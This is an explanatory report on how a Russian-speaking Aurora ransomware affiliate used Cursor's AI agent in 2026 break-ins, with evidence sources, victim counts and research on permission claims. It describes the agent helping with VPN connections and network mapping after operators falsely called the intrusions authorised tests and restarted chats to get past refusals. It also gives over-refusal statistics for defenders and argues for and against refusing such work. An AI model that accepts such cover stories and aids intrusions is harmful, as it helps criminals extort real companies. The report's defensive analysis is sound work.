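# How the Aurora ransomware group used the Cursor AI agent to attack companies in 2026

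## The attacks in brief and the terms needed to follow them

Aurora is a ransomware group, a criminal business that breaks into companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands money to undo the damage. It began claiming victims in spring 2026 and spells its name Aur0ra. On 27 August 2026, the news agency Reuters and two security firms, Gambit Security and CloudSEK, reported that Russian-speaking attackers working with Aurora had used Cursor, a commercial AI coding tool, to help attack companies in Europe and the Americas. Reuters counted at least seven victims (*Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, 2026), and the security firms counted more. The evidence came from a server the attackers had left open to the internet, where Gambit found 28 of their chat sessions with Cursor's AI agent.

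The chat logs run from 8 April to 21 May 2026. Reuters identified six of the victims: Christeyns, a maker of cleaning products in Ghent; Teckentrup, a German manufacturer of garage doors; the Helideck Certification Agency in Scotland, which vets helicopter landing sites; Bayou Title, a title insurance company in Louisiana; a pharmaceutical distributor in Argentina; and a manufacturer in Italy. When the agent refused a request, the operator (the human attacker typing instructions to it) usually got past the refusal by claiming that the intrusion was a test. Reuters could not establish how much the agent contributed to the break-ins, or whether all of them led to data theft and a ransom demand.

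### How a ransomware business works

Ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's files so that they can't be read without a key the attackers hold. Criminals usually divide the work under an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. A core group writes the encrypting program and runs the extortion websites. Affiliates, who work much like freelancers, break into networks, run the program there and share the ransom with the group. Vali Cyber, a security vendor, says Aurora divides the work in the same way.

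CloudSEK (2026) concluded with high confidence that the files on the open server belonged to an Aurora affiliate, not a broker, who breaks into a network only to sell the access. CloudSEK ruled out a broker because the activity continued well past the point where the access was worth selling. The encrypting program was in the same directory, ready to deploy, and the evidence extended to completed ransom payments.

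The share of a ransom that Aurora's affiliates receive seems to vary, although affiliates are commonly thought to work for a fixed percentage. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, followed ransom payments as they were divided between two sides and found splits of 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. Informants separately told CloudSEK that the group and the affiliate negotiate the cut for each victim, partly according to the size of the ransom. The splits are consistent with the informants' account, but the sample is small. The two firms confirmed that two payments came from victims and judged two more to be consistent with that.

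A company with good backups can restore encrypted files without paying, so most groups copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it. Sophos' *Interlock ransomware gang creates volatile situation* describes this practice, commonly called double extortion. The group names its victims and posts their stolen data on a website called a leak site. Some operations are more elaborate. World Leaks, according to the security company Darktrace, has a negotiation portal with live chat, a management panel for affiliates, and a platform that gives journalists access to stolen data 24 hours before everyone else. A name on a leak site typically means that the attackers tried to collect a ransom and failed, as Reuters points out in the case of Bayou Title. Victims who pay tend not to be listed, so leak sites are a poor measure of how many companies a group has attacked.

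### The stages of an intrusion

Encryption comes last, after a good deal of manual work. Check Point Research calls intrusions of this type "human-operated", in contrast to malware that spreads to as many machines as possible.

An attack starts with initial access, the first foothold in the network. Attackers often get it by using a stolen password for the company's VPN, the service that lets employees reach the office network from home, or by exploiting a flaw in a device that nobody has updated. Aurora's operators generally had this access before they turned to Cursor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Gambit's findings, *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*, they gave the agent working credentials or an existing route into the victim's network and asked for help with what came after.

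The next step is reconnaissance. The attacker has access to one machine among hundreds and needs to find out which computers hold the valuable files, which accounts exist, and what each account may do. The first stolen account usually belongs to an ordinary employee and has access to very little, so the attacker also looks for ways to gain privileges. Some of these exploit known flaws in old computers. Others rely on configuration mistakes, or on guessing passwords offline from hashes, the scrambled copies that a network stores in place of the passwords themselves.

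An attacker with enough privileges can collect the data and steal it. CloudSEK found that the Aurora affiliate packed stolen files into 50-gigabyte archives before transferring them out. The next step is encryption. Aurora's Windows program first deletes the snapshots that Windows keeps for recovering lost files. A second version attacks servers that run virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. One physical server can run many of them. The program shuts the virtual machines down and then encrypts their files, so a single infected server can take a large part of a company's systems offline.

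All this can happen quickly. Sophos' *Ungentlemanly behavior*, a study of 15 intrusions by affiliates of a different group, The Gentlemen, found that encryption sometimes began within 24 hours of the first activity after the break-in. Defenders have only that long to notice the intruder and respond. An AI agent would matter even if it only sped up the middle stages, because defenders would have less time.

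### Active Directory and the domain administrator

The middle stages of the attacks mostly centre on Active Directory, a Microsoft system that keeps a single record of every user, computer and permission. Companies with more than a handful of Windows computers tend to manage them through it. The computers it manages form a domain, and the servers that hold the record and check each login are domain controllers. Employees can log in at any desk with the same password, and a technician can change a setting once for every machine in the company, which saves the IT department a lot of work.

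A domain administrator is an account with control over all of those machines. An attacker who obtains one can open file servers, create new users, distribute programs and, on many networks, switch off security software. HEAL Security describes a ransomware group that used the ordinary mechanism for company-wide settings to send its encrypting program to every computer in the domain at once. Without such an account, an attacker may have to take over machines one by one and risk discovery at each. In the chat logs, the operator asks the agent for administrator accounts and is willing to accept any of them.

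### What a coding agent does

Cursor says its product went from completing the next few lines of a programmer's code to carrying out whole tasks. Carrying out whole tasks requires an agent.

A language model by itself only produces text and cannot open a file or start a program. An AI agent combines a model with a surrounding program, the harness, which carries out what the model writes. The user types a goal, and the harness sends it to the model with a description of the available tools. The most important tool is a command line, where a computer accepts typed instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or has failed, or until the user steps in.

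Suppose a shop has a small program that calculates the average value of the previous day's sales, but it crashes every Monday. The owner asks a coding agent to fix it. The model's first command runs the program, which stops with an error message about line 12. The second command displays that line, where the program divides the day's takings by the number of sales. The shop is closed on Sundays, so on Mondays the program divides by zero. The model writes a correction, the harness saves it, and another command runs the program again. If the correction contains a typing error, the new error message goes back to the model, which tries again. The owner never said where the fault was, so the agent had to find it from the output of its own commands.

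The same procedure works outside programming, because the tools used to administer a network also take typed commands and return text. If a tool lists the computers in an office, a model can use that list to choose its next command, much as it used the error message. If a tool rejects a password or reports a missing setting, the model can read the message, adjust the command and try again. Gambit's researchers often saw the agent work this way. Sometimes the operator named a tool or a plan to follow, and sometimes only a goal, such as finding out what rights a certain user had. Infosecurity Magazine reports that most commands did not achieve their purpose on the first attempt, and that the agent then revised them, sometimes successfully.

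The attackers seem to have run Cursor on their own machine and worked on the victim's network remotely, since they had the agent install and configure VPN software and connect to the victim with credentials they supplied. The victims did not need to have Cursor on their computers.

Many coding agents let the user review their plans before they act. xAI's *Introducing Grok Build*, which announces a rival to Cursor, describes a mode in which the user can approve, comment on or rewrite the agent's plan before it starts. This helps protect developers from an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect third parties when the user approving the plan is the attacker.

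### Whose product, whose model

Cursor, which dates from 2023 and was made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, supplied the editor and the harness in these attacks. Customers could choose among models from several AI companies, and Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, writes that developers liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between them. According to Gambit, the agent in the logged sessions used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor sent the operator's requests to the model and ran the commands it returned, so both companies were able to put safeguards along that route.

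The attackers used Sonnet 4.5, a model available to any paying customer. Anthropic released it in 2025 as a mid-tier model, below the larger Opus models. By August 2026 it was well behind the leading models, and Reuters calls it more basic than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose hacking abilities had drawn attention in Washington.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, owned Cursor by 27 August, when headlines called the tool "SpaceX's Cursor", but not during the attacks. The logged sessions begin on 8 April. On 21 April SpaceX announced a $10 billion collaboration with Cursor that included the right to buy it later in the year for $60 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Aurora claimed Bayou Title as a victim on 29 April, according to DeXpose's *Aurora Ransomware Group Targets Bayou Title, Inc*. The logs that Reuters reviewed stop on 21 May, although Infosecurity Magazine gives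 26 May as the end of the activity that Gambit studied. In June SpaceX said that it would go ahead with the purchase, which WTOP (2026) expected to close in the third quarter. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). SpaceX was therefore Cursor's business partner, but not yet its owner, during the last month of the logged attacks. CloudSEK's longer record of the affiliate's activity also ends before the purchase, in July.

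Cursor has also since changed its name to Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. A different Grok Build already existed. xAI, the AI company that SpaceX had bought in February, launched a coding agent under that name on 14 May, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The logs from Aurora's server concern Cursor, not that earlier product. SpaceX has now put the two under one brand, and Cursor's harness runs both. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) notes that the terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google.

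## Who found the evidence and how the victims are counted

Most of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from one operator's mistake. An open server was publishing the operator's home directory, the folder where a Linux computer keeps one user's files. CloudSEK found that the directory appeared online as a plain list of files that anyone could open without a password.

The operator kept a separate set of files for each victim and named them consistently. The files held maps of the victims' Active Directory systems and stolen credentials, including login tickets, the temporary passes that a Windows network issues to signed-in users. The directory that held these files also contained the Cursor chats, Aurora's encryption program and the shell history, a record of the commands typed on the computer. The operator also kept a private repository of home-made tools, including one for collecting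 passwords saved in browsers.

Four parties have examined evidence of this kind, some seeing more of it than others. Gambit Security, a company in Tel Aviv, found the server and read 28 chat sessions between the agent and one or more attackers. CloudSEK, in Singapore, examined the whole directory and could follow the operator's activity from April to July, including work that did not involve Cursor. Reuters reviewed parts of the chats, which were still online in July, according to the full text of its story, published by Ynetnews as *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. The reporters identified six victims from the chats, although neither security firm had published any names.

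Sophos's account came later. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, reports that Sophos recovered files left behind by Cursor in late August and obtained some of the operators' instructions to the agents. Markovic doesn't say whether these files came from the same server.

The four sets of evidence don't fully match. The period Gambit studied ends five days after the chats that Reuters read, perhaps because Reuters saw only part of the set. A larger discrepancy is that CloudSEK describes active use of Cursor in the "final weeks" of the operator's history, which runs to July. CloudSEK may have had later chats than Gambit did, or it may have used the phrase loosely. Sophos's files show models from several companies, whereas Gambit identified Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 28 sessions are therefore probably not a complete record of how Aurora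 used Cursor.

The open directory put the victims at further risk, since anyone who found it could copy the stolen credentials. Before publishing its report, CloudSEK began notifying the organisations in it that Aurora had not yet named on its leak site. It contacted them directly or through national computer emergency response teams, which pass security warnings to companies in their country, and held the report until 27 August to allow time for the notifications. Warnings had to arrive quickly to be useful, because in the fastest case CloudSEK found, barely two weeks passed between the operator's recorded access and the victim's appearance on the leak site. CloudSEK has not published how many organisations responded or whether a warning stopped any attack.

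### Targeted, accessed and extorted

Published victim totals range from three to 55, mostly because the sources counted different things. The lowest comes from Sophos, which found that the agents had gained domain-level control in some networks and that Aurora later named three of those victims on its leak site.

The highest count comes from Ransomware.live's tracker page *Aurora*, which showed 55 listed victims in 15 countries in late October. That total covers all of Aurora's attacks, with or without AI. It was 33 on 31 August, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). In one Aurora attack that Black Hills Information Security investigated, the attackers flooded employees with email and then phoned them, posing as the IT help desk. The Hacker News did not report any use of an AI agent in that attack.

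| Source | Period in 2026 | What the number covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 8 April to 21 May | Companies that attackers broke into with Cursor's help | At least 7 (6 identified) |
| Gambit, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 8 April to 26 May | Organisations against which the operators used Cursor | 10 |
| Gambit, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine | Not given | Organisations in a second cluster of activity, which Gambit links to an Aurora operator with medium confidence | 8, in six countries |
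| CloudSEK | April to July | Organisations that one affiliate compromised, with or without Cursor | More than 20, in nine countries |
| CloudSEK | April to July | The part of that group where the affiliate had domain-level or interactive access | 17 |
| CloudSEK | Up to 27 August | The part of that group that Aurora named on its leak site | 4 |
| Sophos, as reported by Markovic | Not given | Victims on the leak site in whose networks the agents had gained domain-level control | 3 |
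| Ransomware.live | Up to late October | All victims on Aurora's leak site | 55 |

An organisation becomes a target as soon as an attacker tries to get in. CloudSEK found one target that the operator failed to enter. A different ransomware group had broken into it about a year earlier. Gambit's ten organisations are harder to classify, because The Hacker News calls them targets and Infosecurity Magazine calls them victims. Both publications report that the operators started with working credentials or an existing route into the network, which suggests that they had at least some access in each case.

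The level of access varied between victims. CloudSEK recorded control of an entire Active Directory system spread over several sites in manufacturing, but only working stolen credentials in waste management. It calls all of the more than twenty organisations "compromised", but found domain-level or interactive access at only 17. Domain-level access means control of Active Directory, while interactive access lets the attacker use a computer inside the company much as if sitting in front of it. In the remaining cases, the operator may have had little more than a valid password.

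Outsiders rarely see ransom demands. The four companies on the leak site are about a fifth of CloudSEK's total, and Aurora probably tried to extort more companies than these. Some victims may have paid and so stayed off the site, and others may not have been listed yet. Up to a couple of months passed between access and listing, so a company that the operator entered in July might not have appeared until September. CloudSEK also found 7 bitcoin in the wallet that the operator gave one victim for payment. It takes this as a sign that several victims had paid, but a single large ransom could also explain the balance.

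The figures should not be added together, because they probably count some of the same victims. Reuters's seven are probably among Gambit's ten, since both figures come from the chats. If Gambit and CloudSEK worked from the same directory, many of Gambit's ten should also already be in CloudSEK's twenty. UVCyber's *threat advisory aurora ransomware and ai assisted exploitation* instead describes Gambit's ten organisations as "additional" to CloudSEK's twenty and then mentions eight more in the second cluster, which would make at least 38. No one has published a list that matches the victims by name, so the exact overlap is unknown.

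The victims' countries are weak evidence that CloudSEK counted as one set the victims that Gambit divided into two clusters. The six firms Reuters identified are in Belgium, Germany, Britain, the United States, Argentina and Italy. The cluster of eight covers Israel, Germany, Austria, Spain, the United States and Argentina. Together these make nine countries, the same number that CloudSEK gives for its affiliate. The match could be a coincidence, because the countries of Gambit's other targets are not public and CloudSEK left some unidentified victims out of its country count.

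CloudSEK attributes at least 20 victims to one Aurora affiliate, but Reuters attributes them to the group as a whole. Reuters adds that CloudSEK did not separate the break-ins that involved AI from those that didn't.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry on the case, *Hackers Exploit SpaceX's Cursor AI to Breach Seven Companies* (2026), lists ransomware infections and extortion attempts against multiple companies as harm that has already happened. Aurora extorted some companies, but Reuters could not confirm that it extorted all seven, so some of them may not have had their files encrypted.

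### How independent the accounts are

The Hacker News describes the work of Gambit and CloudSEK as two independent analyses, while Markovic writes that both apparently drew on the same exposed directory. Both descriptions can be true, since two teams can read the same files separately. They can catch each other's mistakes that way, so their agreement adds some support to the conclusion that an Aurora operator was using Cursor inside other companies' networks. But if someone had deleted half of the chats or planted false ones, both reports and Reuters's story would contain the same error.

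There is good evidence from outside the directory that it belonged to a real Aurora operator. The ransom note inside the encryption program matches Aurora's published note character for character. *Aur0ra*, an entry in the ransomware tracker of WatchGuard, another security company, gives the same file name for the note and the same negotiation address. The entry also lists a sample of the program other than the two CloudSEK found, so WatchGuard had its own evidence.

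CloudSEK then used a key from the encryption program to read the record of a negotiation that had already ended in a settlement. With TRM Labs, it traced the payment on the blockchain, the public ledger of bitcoin transactions. A forger would have had much more trouble producing such a key than copying a ransom note from the internet. The operator's files can also be checked against Aurora's leak site, where the listings for the four companies match the organisational and technical details in the files.

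Sophos may also have its own evidence. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes the June discovery of a laboratory where an attacker tested malware against security products. Many of its scripts were in Russian. Sophos has since concluded with high confidence that the group behind Aurora used AI for this kind of testing. If the laboratory was Aurora's, Sophos was following the group before Gambit and CloudSEK published their reports in August.

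These checks cover the ransomware, the victims and the money, so they do not confirm what the agent did in the attacks. The evidence for that is the chats and files that Cursor left behind. When the agent writes in a chat that a step succeeded, it is reporting on its own work and may be wrong.

The victims could check some of this against their own records, but none of the six that Reuters identified answered its questions. Those records might not show whether a person or a model typed the commands. According to CloudSEK, the operator sent all traffic to the victims through rented relay computers, mostly in Germany and the United States, so a victim would see a login from one of those machines, often with a valid account. Cursor and Anthropic were better placed to compare the chats with any records they had kept, but neither responded to Reuters in August.

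### What the evidence reveals about the operator

The evidence that the operator speaks Russian is strong. CloudSEK found Russian in everything the operator had written personally, including the attack plans made with Cursor, the notes on each session and the documentation for the home-made tools. This writing is better evidence than the rest of the toolkit, much of which was public code, some of it still carrying its original authors' names. The language of that code reveals very little about the operator who downloaded it.

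Sophos also noticed a clue in the operator logs, which contain slips typed in Cyrillic, the alphabet used for Russian. People who switch a keyboard between two alphabets sometimes forget to switch back and type a few characters in the wrong one. An attacker posing as a Russian speaker could write notes in Russian, but would be less likely to think of faking typing errors.

The choice of victims is also consistent with an operator who has ties to the region. In three months of target lists, scans and records of successful logins, CloudSEK found no internet address or domain from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, and its informants reported the same. Criminals in the region commonly avoid local victims so as not to attract the local police. However, many ransomware groups impose this rule on all their affiliates, including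 those who live elsewhere, so the pattern is better evidence of whom the operator works with than of where the operator lives. Russian is also widely spoken outside Russia, and the rented relays hide where the operator was connecting from.

The short gaps between access and public listing support CloudSEK's view that the operator was an affiliate and not a broker. They look more like one person working through a series of attacks than a broker waiting for buyers.

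It is less clear whether the operator was an affiliate or one of the group's core members. CloudSEK also points to the encryption program in the operator's own files, but a core member who carried out attacks would have it too. Sophos attributes the use of the agents to the group itself, which it believes passed similar technology on to associates. The ransom payments that CloudSEK and TRM Labs traced were at first split between two sides, as they would be between a group and an affiliate, but some of the shares later went to the same places. CloudSEK suggests that the two sides may pool their proceeds, or that the original division was never clear-cut.

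The number of operators is also uncertain. CloudSEK describes a single operator, partly because the same file names and sequence of steps recur from victim to victim. Gambit allowed for more than one. A small team that shared a server and a routine could leave much the same traces.

None of the researchers has publicly identified anyone behind the attacks or reported a connection to the Russian state or any other government. CloudSEK found victims ranging from food companies to luxury goods companies and concluded that the operator took whatever access became available, which is how criminals after money usually work.

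## How the operators persuaded the agent to take part

The operators told Cursor's agent that the work was a test. Reuters reports that, according to Gambit, they claimed the hacking was part of a simulation. Markovic writes that Sophos found the attackers had described the intrusions as diagnostic testing or as authorised work by a red team, a group of security specialists whom a company hires to attack it and find its weaknesses before criminals do. The Russian-language article *«Это просто тест» — и ИИ Cursor открыл русскоговорящим хакерам двери* (Antipov, 2026), whose title begins "It's just a test", mentions both permitted testing and a simulation in a controlled environment.

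Claiming that an attack is a simulation is different from claiming that it is an authorised test. The computers attacked in a simulation exist for the exercise, and nobody depends on them. In an authorised test, they belong to a working company, and someone with the authority to approve the attack has agreed to it. Both claims were false here, but different evidence would count against each.

The agent refused requests a handful of times because it judged them harmful or illegal. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the hacker almost always got past a refusal by restarting the conversation and stressing that the hack was part of a test. Reuters does not give an exact number of refusals or describe the requests that the agent refused.

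Gambit counted hundreds of malicious operations, so refusals were rare. The counts of refusals and operations don't give a refusal rate, since a single request can lead to dozens of commands. Still, the operator seldom needed a second attempt, so the restarts explain only a small part of the agent's cooperation. The rest could be due to the cover story, or to many of the tasks looking like ordinary network administration. The published accounts don't show how much the agent would have done without the cover story.

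### What the recorded reasoning can prove

According to *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks*, the agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode. In this mode the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, as it works towards an answer or action. One log contains the line "This is a test environment, so it is legal." Gambit told Reuters that the chain of thought showed the cover story overriding the agent's safeguards in real time. Max Gannon of the security firm Cofense similarly concluded that the agent had persuaded itself to accept the operators' framing.

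The network was not a test environment, and a test environment would not have made the work legal anyway. Generally, the owner's permission makes an attack on a computer lawful, and breaking in without it is a crime, whether the target is a live system or a test server. In the quoted line, the model inferred that the work was legal from a description of the network, without addressing who had agreed to it.

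The line does show that the model was working partly from the operator's claim, and that the legality of the request had come up, so the agent did not simply overlook the problem. A chain of thought can also affect what happens next, because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own notes.

The line about legality is weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Researchers who planted hints in test questions found that models often used a hint but left it out of their chain of thought. The written reasons can be incomplete, or can justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Perhaps the agent would have run the same commands without the line, because the request resembled thousands of harmless ones. The line is also only one sentence from 28 sessions, quoted because it was striking.

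A proper experiment would give the model the same request many times, with and without the claim, and compare the results. The operator's restarts were a crude version of this, since the agent refused before a restart and usually complied after it. But the operator changed two things at once, opening a new conversation and putting more weight on the cover story. A model's output is also partly random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and help on the next. Some of the restarts might have worked with no mention of a test. The claim probably mattered, since it appears in both the agent's reasoning and the operator's routine, but the logs alone don't justify the word "overriding."

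### Why the agent could not check the story

Authorised testers and criminals do much the same things inside a network, and a server replies to a scan from either in the same way. They also share tools, and much of the operator's kit was public code that any tester could download. The difference is the owner's consent, which testers normally have in a signed document that lists the systems they may attack, the dates, and someone to phone if anything breaks.

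A human contractor who doubted the story could have called Christeyns or Teckentrup, but the agent had only the operator's text and the output of its own commands. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examined how language models respond to users who claim to be their developers. It records the models' own explanations that they had no employee records, credentials, identity service or other trusted means of verification, so a claim in ordinary language proved nothing. The same is true of a user who claims to be a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with permission.

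A model would also be wrong to treat every mention of a simulation as a lie, because AI companies do run their models in simulations to measure how well they can hack and how they behave. Sometimes the description is wrong without anyone meaning to deceive the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the prompt described Claude as being in a simulation with no internet access. The container, the sealed-off environment meant to hold Claude, was misconfigured, so the statement seems to have been untrue.

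When the operators restarted the conversation, any earlier refusals stopped influencing the agent. A refusal stays in the text the model works from for the rest of a conversation and makes another refusal more likely. A new conversation starts without that text unless the surrounding product adds it back in.

A user who is refused can improve their odds by trying again in a new conversation. Suppose a model refuses a certain request four times out of five, and each conversation is independent. The chance that it refuses five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a user who tries five times gets help about two times in three. Real refusals are not independent, and a model may refuse a flagrant request every time. The calculation applies to borderline requests, and a claim of permission makes more requests borderline. Only the companies that run the service can connect one conversation with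 the next, through account monitoring, which a later section covers.

### Signs that could have counted against the story

The agent had some information that might have raised doubts. The table compares the main signs with what a genuine test or a simulation would look like. The last column is partly inference, because only fragments of the chats are public.

| Sign | In an authorised test | In a simulation | Could the agent see it? |
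|---|---|---|---|
| The name of a real company | Normal | Unusual | Probably |
| Working passwords for employees' accounts | Normal | Normal, with invented employees | Yes |
| A connection through a relay | Common | Seldom necessary | Yes |
| Orders to avoid attention | Common | Possible | Yes |
| A search for backup servers | Common | Possible | Yes |
| Ten organisations in about seven weeks | Possible for a large consultancy | Unusual | Not within one conversation |
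| Target lists that leave out the former Soviet republics of the CIS | No obvious reason | No obvious reason | Unclear |
| Ransom notes and negotiations with victims | No | Only as props | No sign of it |

A real company's name is evidence against a simulation. Someone building a practice network has little reason to name it after an existing German manufacturer of garage doors, although a careful builder might copy a real network for realism. But a real name is what one would expect in an authorised test. Noticing the name would therefore have given an agent reason to doubt that it was in a "test environment", but not that the company had ordered a test.

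The stolen passwords were even less useful for determining whether the work was authorized. Companies often give testers an ordinary employee's account at the start to find out what an intruder could do after getting in, and Aurora's agent began from a similar position. A password looks the same whether the company issued it to a tester or a thief bought it. Markovic writes that in one of the instructions Sophos obtained, the operator even offered to set up accounts for the agent, much as a client would for a contractor.

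The operator worked through rented relay computers and gave the agent rules for avoiding detection. This secrecy is similarly ambiguous, because red teams do both when a client wants to know whether its security staff would notice a real attack.

The clearest evidence of a crime was outside the agent's part of the work. Markovic reports that people, not agents, broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware. The agent worked on the middle stages of the attack, which most resemble a legitimate test. Nothing indicates that the operators divided the work this way to deceive the agent, and they may have preferred to do the riskiest steps themselves. But an investigator reading the whole directory could see an encryption program and a trail to the ransom payments, while the agent, as far as the published chats show, saw a network and a request for an administrator account.

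The visible signs gave the agent reason to ask who the client was and which systems the test covered, but did not prove that the operator was lying. A prepared operator could also have invented answers to those questions.

### How models respond to claims of permission

Several experiments published in 2026 tested how models handle security work when a user says it is authorised. The results varied considerably with the setting.

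*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the Aurora case. The researchers ran models from four providers against the same vulnerable target, 400 times in all, and described the task to the models as an authorised penetration test. No model refused because of the task's content, so the researchers could not study whether refusals were consistent, as they had originally planned. They also searched Claude's logs by hand for phrases typical of a refusal and found none.

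The paper takes this as support for Wei and colleagues' earlier explanation that a model's training to be helpful competes with its training to be safe, and that the wording of a request can determine which prevails. That may be right, but every run used the claim of authorisation, so the experiment cannot separate the claim's effect from a general willingness to attack a practice target. It does indicate that the small number of refusals in the Aurora logs was not limited to Cursor or to one model.

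*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) looked at the reasons agents gave for complying with requests in hacking challenges. The most common were that the user had explicit authorisation, the work had a defined scope, and reconnaissance was permissible. For three weaker models (Nova 2 Lite, Nemotron Super 120B and Gemini 3 Flash), a prompt that assigned the role of a security researcher was enough. Claude models often added a note at the end telling the user to disregard the help if they had no authorisation. The paper calls such concerns "quite worthless" because the user already has what they asked for.

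Claude Opus 4.5 went further than the others, but only after it had already helped. It apologised and asked for documents to prove the authorisation. The researchers call this a worrying trend because anyone can easily forge such documents.

Models are stricter about unverified claims in other settings. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, users claimed to be the model's developer and asked for sensitive internal information. The study's most uniform result was that models rejected the bare claim. They gave the reason described above, that they could not check who was typing. Yet the agents in the hacking experiments accepted a claim that was no easier to verify. One possible reason is that IT staff ask for network scans every day, whereas a request for a model's own secrets is suspicious in itself.

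*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that claiming permission can make models more likely to refuse a request. It analysed 2,390 requests from real defenders, people working to protect computer systems. In some, the defenders said that they were on the defending team or that the work was for a sanctioned competition. Models refused 21.8% of these requests, a higher rate than for requests without such a statement. The gap was widest when the request also contained security-sensitive terms of the kind that attackers use. Among these requests, models refused 50.0% of those that claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. The paper suggests that models may interpret the claim as a jailbreak, an attempt to talk them out of their safeguards.

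This does not necessarily contradict the 400 runs without a refusal, which gave an agent one assignment against a fixed target, while the defenders' requests covered many tasks and went to different models. The defenders may also have mentioned their authorisation mostly when a request sounded bad, which would explain part of the gap. Together, the two results indicate that a claim of permission has no consistent effect. It can accompany complete cooperation in one setting and more frequent refusals in another, and the model has no confirmation of the claim in either.

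Some suspicion of a user's claim to have permission would be reasonable. If nine out of ten genuine testers and nine out of ten criminals make the claim, it doesn't change the odds that a user is a criminal. But if testers mention permission less often than criminals, because they take it for granted, the claim should make a model slightly more suspicious. Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at Sophos, told Help Net Security that criminals had used harmless-sounding framings such as the red-team pretext in a number of cases over the previous year.

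### Whether agents should refuse such work

One response is for commercial agents to refuse all work that involves breaking into networks, whatever the user says. The argument for this is that the model cannot tell a tester from an attacker, and refusing a tester does much less harm than helping an attacker. A tester who is refused loses some time but can do the job with the tools testers used before AI agents existed. A company whose attacker gets help may lose its data and weeks of business, and unlike the user and the AI provider, it never agreed to take that risk.

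Defenders reply that they need the same help, often urgently. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found the highest refusal rates on the tasks most critical to incident response (stopping an attack and repairing the damage). Attackers can encrypt files so soon after breaking in that a few lost hours matter more to a defender than the first argument implies. Defenders are also more likely than criminals to be limited to the tool their employer has approved. A criminal can switch to another model, and Aurora's operators used models from several companies. Switching takes effort, though, and the operators kept returning to commercial products even though they could have avoided all safeguards by running their own modified model.

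A total ban would also be hard to define, because much of what the operators asked for is routine work for an IT department, such as installing a VPN program, listing the computers on a network and checking what rights a user has. A ban that covered these tasks would make the agent useless to administrators, while a narrower one would still let it give attackers a good deal of help.

The better rule is probably for an agent to judge a request as if the user had not claimed to have permission. It can list a user's rights if it would do so for an anonymous customer, but if it would refuse to attack a server's login system for that customer, it should still refuse when the customer says the work is a test. Permission for the more dangerous work would then have to come from outside the conversation, for example through identity checks by the provider. This would still disadvantage some honest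 people, such as students and independent testers who cannot easily prove what they do.

Even a model that followed this rule perfectly would still help intruders with the routine steps. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) therefore advises companies to treat AI safeguards as one layer of protection and to rely on their own permissions, network separation and monitoring to limit the damage. Those controls apply to intruders with a stolen password no matter what they have told an AI agent.

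## What the agent did inside the networks and where it failed

Nobody has published a complete log of any Aurora intrusion, and the log lines quoted in the press come from several victims' networks. The order of events is still fairly clear because the operator followed a routine. CloudSEK found the same discovery steps in the same order at one victim after another.

### Connecting with access the operator already had

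eSecurity Planet summarised the case by writing that Cursor had reportedly sped up "reconnaissance, VPN access and exploitation attempts". The middle item could give the impression that the agent broke into companies' VPNs. What it did was closer to setting up a new employee's laptop. As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the agent installed the software and logged in with the operators' credentials, or sent its traffic through a tunnel they had already opened.

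According to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan, the agent wrote "Great! VPN connected successfully!" in the chat about the Argentine pharmaceutical distributor. The login used access that the operator already had.

The sources differ slightly on how often the operators started with such access. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as the general pattern, while Antipov (2026), in *«Это просто тест»*, writes that the group had credentials or a foothold "in some cases". Neither describes the agent getting in from outside by itself.

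Little is known about how the operators obtained the access. CloudSEK found attack code for at least a dozen software flaws among the operator's files, including a toolkit for FortiOS, the system that runs Fortinet's firewalls. Many companies use these firewalls as the entrance to their VPN, so the operators may have gained some of the access that way.

### Mapping computers, accounts and permissions

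Once connected, the agent scanned the internal network, trying a range of addresses to find which computers answered and what services they offered. It also queried Active Directory. An ordinary employee's account can normally read most of that directory, because everyday programs need to look up colleagues, groups and printers. An intruder with a single stolen password can therefore get a fairly complete list of the company's accounts and machines.

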